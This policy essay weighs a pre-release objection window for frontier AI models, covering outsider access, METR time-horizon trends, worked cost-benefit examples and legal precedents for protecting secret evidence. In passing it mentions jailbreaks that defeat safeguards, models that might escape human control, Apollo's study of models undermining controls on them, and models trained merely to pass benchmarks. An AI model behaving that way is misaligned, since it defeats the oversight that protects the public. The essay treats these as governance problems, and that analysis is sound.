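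Winning an objection doesn't always settle the matter either. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes and found that successes were often partial or reversible. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to complain, or made a small concession and waited. The facial recognition company Clearview AI has not complied with European privacy fines, and regulators have struggled to collect because it has no offices or assets in the EU. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. A release authority could do part of that work by checking that developers make the repairs it orders.

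### What outsiders can say without the model

A serious objection is that most outsiders wouldn't have the model before its release, so they might have little to say about it. Companies that petitioned the FDA against generic drugs had the same problem, because they couldn't see the applications. Similarly, some of the most important findings in METR's reviews depended on material that the public never saw.

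Outsiders can help even without access to the new model. They can compare a developer's promises with its published test results, as the Midas Project did. Developers usually publish the results on the day of release, so outsiders would need to get them earlier for a window to help. They can also point out that a test was too easy, or that the developer's list of attempted attacks omits a jailbreak that worked on the previous model. A power grid operator can report that it can't install a software fix before the autumn, which might be a good reason to delay a model that can exploit the flaw.

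Outsiders' criticisms will be easier to judge for some dangers than for others. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Good results on a benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. An objector who raised the danger of escape before a release would probably just exchange opinions with the developer. A dispute over whether a safeguard blocks a known attack would be much easier to settle.

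How much a window adds could depend heavily on whether outsiders can test the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an authority reviews 20 frontier releases a year, and two of them have a serious flaw that the developer and the government have both missed. If outsiders working from documents alone caught one in 20 of these flaws, they would find about one every ten years. If they could test the model and caught half, they would find about one a year. Even one catch in ten years could be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster. But the authority would have to open a window for all 20 releases in either case, so a window without access to the model would impose much of the same burden for a much smaller benefit.

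For hosted models, improving existing complaint routes could achieve much of what a window would, but after launch. Outsiders find flaws quickly once they can use a model, and the developer can still withdraw it. Requiring developers to answer well-supported complaints within days might therefore add more than a window before launch. For open weights, complaints after release would come too late. A developer could instead offer the model through its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights, so that outsiders could test it and object while the developer could still withhold them. Outsiders couldn't test every modification that someone might later make to the weights, but they would have far more evidence than a summary of the developer's tests provides.

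## How much delay and misuse should be expected?

Giving outsiders a few weeks to test a model would delay its release even if nobody objected, and an objection could add months. A year's delay may leave a model well behind its competitors, whereas a company that waits a year for a factory permit can still build much the same factory.

### How far AI moves during a legal case

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the pace of AI using time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. Models usually finish tasks several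 times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 3.3 times during a 12-month case (12 ÷ 3.6), growing about tenfold (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The table applies the same arithmetic to other waits.

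| Wait | Length | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A short objection window | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| EU window for opposing a trademark | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| FDA deadline for petitions against generic drugs | 150 days | 2.6 times |
| A one-year case | 12 months | 10 times |
| US post-grant patent review, from petition to ruling | 18 months | 32 times |
| US trademark case decided after trial | 151 weeks | About 800 times |

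The last figure is not a reliable forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold for three years. Thirty days is a modest delay by comparison, and objectors might find it barely enough time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon. The test runs should take only about a day, but its staff also have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated.

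A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't make models ten times as useful or dangerous. A METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, written by one of the original paper's main authors, warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, partly because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. Horizons also differ greatly between fields, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

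Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI also found most of the recent acceleration in those two fields. Progress has been slower on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly models are improving at finding software flaws, but a poor one to how quickly they are improving at helping someone make a biological virus.

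The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 over 12 months. The horizons of individual models were much less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That matters less for current models, whose horizons are well above the range where Fithian found the irregularity.

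Naam (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't affect the table, which depends only on the rate of growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If real work is a better guide than METR's tasks, a year's delay would mean forgoing less progress than a factor of 10 suggests.

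The effect of a delay also depends on who has to wait. If every developer waited 30 days, the public would get each model about 30 days later. The lag wouldn't grow from one release to the next, because developers could use the finished model internally and train the next one during the wait. A case that delays only one developer hurts that company more, since its competitors keep releasing models and some of its customers may switch to them permanently.

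### A simple model of costs and benefits

A rough calculation can show when a window would be worth having:

- Expected cost of delay = chance of an objection × chance that it leads to a stay × days lost × value per day
- Expected benefit = chance that the release is seriously harmful × chance that an objection reveals this in time × harm avoided

The following numbers are invented. Suppose half of all releases draw an objection, 40 percent of objections lead to a stay, the average stay lasts 60 days, and each day of delay costs $5 million. The expected cost of delay is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 × $5 million, or $60 million per release.

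To estimate the benefit, suppose one release in 100 would cause $50 billion in harm, and objectors working from documents alone would catch 5 percent of those cases in time. The expected benefit per release is 0.01 × 0.05 × $50 billion, or $25 million. With these numbers, the window costs more than twice what it saves, but other assumptions give a different answer.

| Change to the example | Expected cost | Expected benefit |
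|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $25 million |
| Every objection leads to a stay | $150 million | $25 million |
| A stay lasts a year | $365 million | $25 million |
| Outsiders can test the model and catch half the harmful releases | $60 million | $250 million |
| The harm avoided is $500 billion | $60 million | $250 million |
| Outsiders can test the model, but a stay lasts a year | $365 million | $250 million |

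Each side is a product, so doubling any input doubles the result for that side, and the answer depends most on the inputs that could be wrong by a large factor. A developer can estimate the value of a day from its sales, perhaps to within a factor of two or three. An estimate of the harm avoided could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because a model might help someone do anything from shutting down a few hospitals' computers to starting a pandemic that costs trillions of dollars. Two people could agree on every detail of the procedure and still disagree about whether to have it, because one takes the risk of a pandemic more seriously.

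Lawmakers can do little about that uncertainty, but they can decide how long a stay lasts and whether outsiders can test the model. For the window to break even in the example, the harm avoided would have to reach $120 billion without testing, but only $12 billion with it.

The cost formula leaves out the delay that the window itself adds to every release. At $5 million a day, a 30-day window would cost $150 million even if nobody objected, more than the expected cost of the stays. The authority could avoid most of this cost by running the window at the same time as its own review. Federal agencies can already get up to 30 days with a model under the President's voluntary framework, so a window within that period might add little or no delay.

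The benefits considered here don't include fixes that developers would make because they expected outsiders to examine their evidence. Those fixes could be worth more than the objections themselves, but they would be hard to count.

### Who else pays for a delay

The value of a day includes what customers and others lose, as well as the developer's lost sales. It should count only the new model's advantage over the best one already available, since most customers can keep using the old one.

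That advantage can be large for people who defend computer systems, because they use frontier models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The June order against Anthropic took Mythos 5 away from partners who were doing this, and the first to regain access waited two weeks.

Whether a delay hurts defenders depends on what attackers already have. If attackers can use a comparable model, holding back a new one mainly hurts defenders. If they can't, a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws in their systems, provided they can use the new model to find them. Sexton recommends releasing models in tiers, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure, and making any decision to block a release temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. A stay that applied only to public access would fit that approach, because trusted partners could keep working with the model.

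Tiered access doesn't help everyone. Volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, or the only technician at a small hospital, may never get onto a list of trusted partners. They would wait longest for the tool while attackers looked for ways to get it. A longer list would help them, but each new partner is another place someone could steal access from.

Other losses are spread across so many people that none of them would lose enough to come forward. A chemist whose work would have gone slightly faster with the new model, for example, is unlikely to hire a lawyer to argue for its release. The authority could invite users to file short statements in favor of a release, so that the developer isn't the only one making that case.

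### Rivals outside the rule

A long delay could give the lead to a foreign developer that doesn't have to wait. Suppose that developer is six months behind an American company. A 30-day wait would reduce the American lead to five months, a real but probably tolerable loss. A year-long case would leave the American model six months behind when it came out. The competitive argument is therefore much stronger against long cases than against short windows.

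Rivals also reduce the benefit of stopping a release, because the formula should count only harm that wouldn't have happened anyway. If a developer not covered by the rule will publish open weights with the same dangerous ability in six months, blocking the first model only postpones the danger. The delay could still be valuable, but mainly if software companies used it to fix flaws or health agencies used it to prepare for an outbreak.

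Developers have an interest in saying that a rival is about to catch up, and nobody can check such a forecast in advance. Holding back a model may also slow the developer's rivals, because companies sometimes train their models on a stronger model's answers.

The authority could require an objector to show that a model adds to the danger from models already available. Anthropic made a similar point about the Fable 5 jailbreak. The requirement is sensible because blocking a model that adds no danger has drawbacks and no benefit. But if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them could pass while the total danger grew. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the models available two years earlier, would avoid that problem but lead to more objections against models that make little difference by themselves.

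### Objections filed for money

In 2015 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass began challenging drug patents through a group of companies called the Coalition for Affordable Drugs. Managing IP's *A truthful irrelevancy* reports that the Coalition had filed 19 petitions by the time it answered a complaint from Celgene, one of the drug companies it targeted.

Celgene accused Bass of trying to push down its share price and profit by short selling, according to *Bass Escapes Sanctions in Celgene IPR* (Queler and Shankar, 2015). A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later, making money if the price has fallen. Bass could therefore have profited from a petition that frightened investors, even if it eventually failed and nobody paid the Coalition to withdraw it.

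The Patent Trial and Appeal Board refused to sanction the Coalition, holding that an economic motive alone isn't an abuse and that short selling is legal. Big Molecule Watch's *PTAB Denied Motions for Sanctions Against the Coalition for Affordable Drugs VI* (2015) quotes the Board's remark that "profit is at the heart of nearly every patent". The Board later cancelled nearly all the claims in two of the Celgene patents, and the Federal Circuit upheld those rulings in 2019. If the Board had dismissed the petitions because of Bass's motive, Celgene would have kept those invalid claims.

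Investors could try the same thing with AI companies. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so an objection to one of its models could move its share price. The authority could make objectors disclose any bet on the developer's shares. It would also have good reason to decide such objections quickly, since an investor can profit from the uncertainty while a case is pending.

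OpenSky Industries, a little-known company, tried to get paid for backing down from a patent challenge. In 2021 a jury ordered Intel to pay $2.2 billion for infringing two patents owned by VLSI Technology. Bloomberg Government's *VLSI Patent Challenger's $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal* (2026) recounts that a few months later, OpenSky asked the Board to review one of the patents. Intel, which stood to benefit if the patent was cancelled, joined the case.

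According to USPTO's *Director Vidal issues a precedential Director review decision* (2022), Kathi Vidal, the office's Director at the time, concluded that OpenSky had filed the petition to extract money from both companies and had proposed to undermine its own case so that VLSI would pay. A second company, Patent Quality Assurance, challenged the other patent. Vidal found that it too had tried to extract a payment from VLSI and had falsely claimed an exclusive arrangement with a witness, according to USPTO's *Director Vidal issues decisions on Director review in two cases* (2022).

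Vidal punished OpenSky but let its challenge continue. IPWatchdog's *Vidal Awards VLSI Attorney Fees for OpenSky Abuse* (2024) describes how she reduced OpenSky to a "silent understudy" and put Intel in charge of the case. The Board then found the case compelling, and in 2023 it held the challenged claims of both patents invalid. As with the Coalition, a petitioner with poor motives had brought a challenge that had merit.

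The penalty came slowly and was small compared with the stakes. In December 2023, Vidal ordered OpenSky to pay VLSI $413,264.15 in legal fees (USPTO, 2023), about one five-thousandth of the verdict against Intel. In May 2026, Federal Circuit judges suggested that they might not have the power to review the sanctions (Kass, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga*), and OpenSky was still contesting the order in June.

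An AI developer would be easier to pressure than VLSI was, because a patent stays in force during a review, while a stay would delay the developer's release. In the invented example, a 60-day stay costs $300 million, so a developer might pay a great deal to get rid of even an objection it expected to defeat. The authority could remove much of the temptation to make such deals by requiring both sides to disclose any settlement and by deciding the objection even if the objector withdrew.

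### Rivals, nominees and repeat filings

Competitors could profit from a delay even if the developer paid them nothing, much as brand-name drug companies could by petitioning against generics. If a rival captured half of the $5 million the developer lost each day, a 60-day stay would be worth $150 million to that rival.

AI companies might be more hesitant than drug companies to file weak objections, because each leading developer releases new models several times a year and a company that files a weak objection can expect one in return. But fear of retaliation could also lead developers to tacitly agree not to object to each other's models, even when they find something dangerous. A window that relied on competitors for evidence would then fail to catch those dangers.

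A rival that doesn't want to start such a fight could object through somebody else. It could pay for a consultant's research, give a small nonprofit a grant, or set up a company with an unfamiliar name. The evidence might be just as good, but the authority would have more reason to look for omissions, such as the fact that the rival's own model has the same flaw.

Repeat filings would be especially tempting with AI models because there is almost always another jailbreak to find. Someone whose objection is rejected can file again with a slightly different prompt and call it new evidence. Sometimes it will be, such as when the developer has blocked the original wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The second objection would then be more informative than the first.

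### Mass objections and objections written by AI

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", a set of rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against the repeal under invented names. The Commission repealed the rules that December. The fakes may not have changed the result, because agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count comments, but they made it very hard to tell what the public thought.

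Most of the fake comments repeated the same few texts, so investigators could group them. AI can write a different text for each sender and tailor it to the case. In Britain, a service called Objector was charging £45 in late 2025 to scan a planning application, rank possible grounds for opposing it and draft the objection. It could help residents make a relevant argument if they can't afford a planning lawyer. But lawyers have also found AI-written planning objections that cite nonexistent cases, and an official has to check each reference before dismissing it.

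British planning officers aren't supposed to count objections either. In many areas, though, enough objections will send an application to a committee of councillors instead of an official, which can cause delay. A law on model releases should avoid any trigger based on the number of objections.

The number of objections alone could overwhelm an authority. If it received 10,000 objections and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. Software could sort and summarize them, but it might overlook a badly written objection that described a real danger.

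Requiring a reproducible test would stop most form letters, but it may not stop AI-generated objections for long. Models have improved fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and bypassing a safeguard is often one of them. People will probably be able to use thousands of AI agents to find jailbreaks and attach a working demonstration to every objection. Many of the jailbreaks would be genuine but trivial, such as a way to make the model explain something already in textbooks. The authority would therefore need to assess how much harm a flaw could do as well as whether the test works. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help, though the companies subject to objections shouldn't have the final say on it.

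### Countermeasures and their costs

Most measures against abuse also make it harder to bring a sound objection. The table pairs each abuse with the measures that seem most likely to work against it.

| Abuse | Countermeasure | Cost to honest objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals buying time | Stays that expire automatically | A sound but complicated case may run out of time |
| Demands for payment | Disclosure of settlements; rulings even after withdrawal | They can't settle privately |
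| Bets on the developer's shares | Disclosure of financial positions; quick rulings | Some loss of privacy |
| Nominees | Disclosure of funders | People who fear retaliation may stay silent |
| Repeat filings | Estoppel | They may be unable to use better evidence later |
| Mass objections | Fees; identity checks; screening | Poorer groups and those without laboratories may drop out |
| Invented evidence | Sworn statements; sanctions | People may hesitate to report a danger they aren't sure about |

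Filing fees would deter mass objections but do little to stop a wealthy objector. With a $1,000 fee, 10,000 fake objections would cost $10 million, but a rival with $150 million to gain would readily pay for one. The patent office charges tens of thousands of dollars for a review, and that didn't deter OpenSky or the Coalition. The authority could refund the fee to anyone whose objection passed screening and waive it for people who couldn't afford it.

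Most honest objectors can easily disclose their funders, which helps the authority see where to look for bias. Disclosure is more dangerous for an employee of the developer, or for a researcher who depends on the developer for access to its models. These objectors could give their names and funding sources to the authority alone. A developer would dislike facing an anonymous accuser, but it could still run the accuser's test.

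Objectors can swear to facts they know firsthand, such as who paid them, when they found a flaw and what happened when they ran the test. Petitioners under the drug law make similar statements. Sworn evidence works poorly for predictions, because an honest expert can't swear that a model will cause a disaster. Punishing forecasts that turn out to be wrong would mostly silence careful people.

Fast screening would do the most against weak objections. If an authority took six weeks to decide whether an objection deserved a hearing, a rival seeking delay would get much of what it wanted. Therefore, either releases other than open weights should go ahead as planned during screening, or the authority should have only a few days to screen objections.

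Estoppel should be narrower for models than for patents. Stopping challengers from later raising points they could have raised the first time makes sense when a search of old documents can turn up most of the evidence, but nobody can search all the ways of prompting a model. A fairer rule would stop a losing objector from using the same test against the same version again, but allow a materially different test or an objection to the next version.

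Sanctions come too late to protect a developer from delay, as VLSI's experience suggests, and a shell company may have no money left to pay them. The authority could require a deposit from commercial objectors who request a stay, and keep it if they lie or ask for payment to drop the objection. It shouldn't keep the deposit just because the objection fails, or few people would risk bringing a close case. When it finds misconduct, it should follow Vidal's example and let a sound objection continue without the person who abused it.

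Automatic expiry does the most to remove the reward for delay. If a stay ends after, say, 21 days unless the authority finds a serious danger, a rival knows in advance how short a delay it can cause. But a deadline also gives the developer a reason to stall, and an understaffed authority might let a dangerous model through because it hadn't finished its review. The countdown should pause whenever the developer fails to provide access or documents the authority has requested.

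When the time limit expires on an open-weight release, the developer should perhaps provide hosted access for a further limited period instead of publishing the weights. That would give objectors with weak cases more power over open-weight releases than over others, and it would most affect smaller developers, who often rely on publishing weights to attract users.

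## Can an objection be tested without exposing security details?

Someone who objects that a model's safeguards are weak will want to see how the developer tested them, but a full account of those tests could help an attacker. Courts and regulators have handled evidence like this for decades, mostly by letting a few people see it and threatening to punish them if they disclose it.

### What a hearing might ask for

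At least five kinds of evidence could be relevant to an objection and harmful to publish.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Harm if it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Whether the model gives real help with a weapon or a cyberattack | Malicious users learn what the model is good at |
| Known weaknesses in the safeguards | Whether the developer found and fixed them | Attackers get a starting point |
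| Protection of the weights | Whether a thief could steal the model | Thieves and foreign spies learn where the gaps are |
| Private test questions | Whether the tests were hard enough | Developers can train on them, so later scores mean less |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods and computing power | Whether the developer's forecasts are believable | Competitors catch up faster |

Some of these details need to stay secret longer than others. Once a developer has fixed a weakness in a safeguard, publishing it usually does much less damage, so an authority could seal that part of the file for only a few weeks. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a similar delay, to allow time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But a private test question loses its value as soon as developers can train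 on it, and results on biological weapons could still help someone years later.

Companies can often publish a conclusion and share the details with a smaller audience. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that a developer could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its safety commitments, and tell only its home government or another trusted body which of five security levels it has reached and how it protects the weights. Belfield adds that sharing commercial secrets with a government, or with everyone, shouldn't raise competition concerns, but sharing them privately with selected competitors might. This is a good reason not to give a rival developer the evidence file, even if its objection is sound.

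The objector's own evidence may be just as dangerous to publish. A working demonstration that defeats a safeguard should go to the authority in confidence, with only a general description in the public file.

Even the decision to hold a closed session can reveal something. METR (2026) warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. If an authority closed its hearings only after finding a serious flaw, anyone could infer from a closed hearing that it had found one. It would be safer to hear certain subjects, such as the protection of the weights, in private every time.

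### Graymail

A developer that withholds evidence may lose the dispute because the authority can't check its claims, but disclosing the evidence may give up a secret worth more than an early release. An objector may care more about the documents than the ruling. A competitor would gain from reading about training methods even if its objection failed, and a campaign group might want material that embarrasses the company.

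A party can also use the threat of exposure to force a settlement. American lawyers use the term "graymail" for a defendant's threat to reveal government secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. The secrets may be relevant to the defense, so a judge can't simply dismiss the threat as blackmail. An objector to a model's release could similarly demand a full list of its weaknesses and then offer to withdraw the objection for a price.

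Congress responded to graymail with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which applies to criminal cases. Its main steps take place before the trial:

1. The defendant gives notice of any classified information they expect to reveal.
2. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if the Attorney General asks for one, whether the information is relevant and admissible.
3. If it is, the government can offer a summary or admit the relevant facts instead. The judge accepts the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make their defense.
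4. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the defendant has to keep the secret, but the government pays for its refusal. The judge normally dismisses the charges, or can choose a smaller penalty, such as ruling against the government on one issue.

The government sometimes loses a prosecution to keep information secret. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged in the Iran-Contra affair, because the Attorney General would not allow disclosure of classified information that the judge considered essential to the defense.

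A release authority could copy the fourth step by letting a developer keep a test result secret and then assuming the result was unfavorable. For that to be fair, the authority would first have to rule that the evidence was relevant, as a judge does in the second step. Otherwise an objector could win just by asking for something that no responsible company would reveal.

In a criminal case, though, the government has good reason to protect its secrets because it would be harmed if they got out. A developer might reveal dangerous details if they helped it win approval, since much of the harm would fall on other people. The authority would therefore need the power to seal evidence even when neither side asked for it.

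### Nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for people who need confidential documents to write an objection. The procedure separates ordinary sensitive information, such as a manufacturer's design data, from "safeguards information", which describes how guards, barriers and alarms protect nuclear plants and materials.

Under the Commission's standard order, a would-be objector has ten days from the public notice of a case to request either kind. The request must explain the person's interest in the case and why they need the documents. Commission staff then have ten days to decide whether the person is likely to have standing and has a real need. Anyone who wants safeguards information must also show the technical knowledge to use it, provide fingerprints, and pass a background check.

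Successful applicants typically sign a nondisclosure agreement and have 25 days after receiving the documents to file objections based on them. Applicants rejected by the staff can ask an administrative judge to review the decision, and a company can ask for review of a decision to grant access if it expects disclosure to harm it. People who disclose safeguards information without permission face civil fines, and prosecution if they do it willfully.

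This procedure addresses one of the main complaints about drug approvals, that petitioners usually can't see the application they are contesting. But the Commission's standard schedule allows about six months for the background check, which is longer than any tolerable delay to a model release. An AI authority would therefore have to vet potential objectors, or at least a pool of experts who could work for them, before any case began.

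The Commission can also refuse to let objectors see the evidence at all. In 2006, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a residents' group in California, persuaded a federal appeals court that the Commission had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned store for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. The Commission did the analysis but based it partly on secret material. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see and contest that material. The Commission refused, and the same court upheld the refusal in 2011, so the group could not check the secret part of the analysis.

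### Protective orders in patent review

Patent challengers and owners are often competitors, so the Patent Trial and Appeal Board has to protect secrets that the other side could use. A party with a confidential document files it under seal, usually with a redacted public copy, and asks for a protective order. The Board decides whether there is good cause to keep the document from the public.

The Board's default order lets the parties, their lawyers and their outside experts read a sealed document once they have agreed in writing to keep it secret. The experts must also certify that they don't work for a competitor of any party. The parties can ask for a stricter order that lets only outside lawyers and experts read the document. Sealed material normally becomes public 45 days after the case ends, unless its owner persuades the Board to remove it from the record.

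If someone breaks the order, the Board can treat disputed facts as proven against them, exclude their evidence, make them pay the other side's expenses or decide the case against them. These penalties give a company that wants to win a reason to comply, but they matter much less to a shell company or to an objector whose real aim was to get the document.

Confidential details can also leak by mistake. In a federal patent case between Apple and Samsung, a junior lawyer at Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to black out all the confidential license terms in an expert's report. Dozens of Samsung employees got access to Apple's terms with Nokia, which they weren't supposed to see. In 2014 the judge ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in expenses. Money can partly compensate a company for leaked license terms, but it would do little for people attacked with a leaked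 method.

The strict version of the order also stops a lawyer from asking the client whether the other side's evidence is right. Large companies can manage because they can afford outside experts who understand the documents. A patients' group that objected to a model but had no expert of its own would have nobody who could read the file for it.

### Special advocates in British courts

British judges can decide a case on evidence that one side never sees. Parliament created this system in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to ordinary civil suits.

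The government usually asks for the closed hearing. The judge has to find that disclosing the material would damage national security and that a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. During the closed part, the excluded person and their lawyers leave the courtroom. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister whom the Attorney General appoints, stays to represent the person's interests.

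The special advocate can talk freely with the excluded person before reading the secret evidence, but afterward needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case. The advocate can cross-examine witnesses and argue that parts of the evidence don't need to be secret. If the judge agrees, the government has to release those parts or a summary of them, or it may have to stop relying on them. An advocate who leaked the evidence could face prosecution under the Official Secrets Acts.

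The system's main flaw is that it excludes the person who could best explain or contradict the evidence. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates effectively. Later rulings haven't guaranteed the same minimum in every type of case.

A dispute over an informant for MI5, the domestic security service, shows how long false evidence can go uncorrected. MI5 told three courts that it had never departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents were, but an officer had told a BBC reporter that the informant was an agent. MI5 admitted in 2025 that its evidence was false, but only after the BBC could prove what the officer had said. An excluded objector might hold that kind of proof without knowing that it mattered.

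In a dispute over an AI model, a barrister alone would probably be a poor substitute for the objector, because someone would have to notice problems such as a safety test that used an easier version of the disputed task. The special advocate would need to be a technical expert or work with one who has the same clearance.

### What AI companies let outsiders see

AI companies began giving outside evaluators much deeper access in autumn 2026, under private agreements. In October, Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially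 sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine the evidence and report their conclusions instead.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require limited redactions. In the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the redactions left the highest-level conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

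METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. For an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. There too, it tried to mark each place where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions.

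In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols, including a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a responsible disclosure period around publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. It covers the computing costs, but Transluce takes no payment.

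Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. The second restriction would make an objection window unworkable, because an objection before launch would nearly always concern an unreleased model. The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee is outside the project, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

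Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what the company had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that pledge unmet but still welcomes the program because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

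The limits may also affect what assessors can find out. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for a four-month pilot to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. The public knows about the problem partly because Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

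An embedded assessor resembles a special advocate in that both see secret evidence on behalf of people who can't. But the assessor has no objector to represent, and the company being assessed decides who gets access. A release authority could use the same people and equipment only if it appointed the assessors itself and could order the company to give them what they needed.

### How the risk grows with each reader

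To use invented numbers, suppose 40 people see a confidential file and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent.

| People who see the file | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

A contested hearing could easily have 40 readers, including both sides' lawyers and experts and the authority's own staff, testers and judges. The risk also accumulates across cases. If each reader independently had about a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in each case, an authority that heard 20 cases a year would have a 98 percent chance of at least one leak that year.

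Dividing the file reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose the 40 people worked in four groups of ten, and each group saw a different quarter of the file. The chance of a leak somewhere would still be 18 percent, but the chance that any particular quarter would leak would be only 5 percent. METR similarly lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by a codename. METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, rehearses with them how to answer sensitive questions, and logs slips and near misses.

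The calculation probably errs in treating people's chances of leaking as independent, since a single break-in at a law firm could expose every document its lawyers hold. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A small nonprofit that received the same documents for one hearing would be an easier target. It would be safer for its experts to read them in a secure room at the authority, without phones or copies.

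The 18 percent covers only the risk from the hearing, and some secrets could already leak from inside the company. If 400 employees had seen the file and were just as likely to leak it, the chance of a leak would be 87 percent before the hearing and 89 percent with the 40 extra readers. The hearing would add far more risk to a secret that only five employees knew. An authority could ask the developer how many people already had access before accepting that a document was too sensitive to show one more expert.

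### Evidence the objector can't answer

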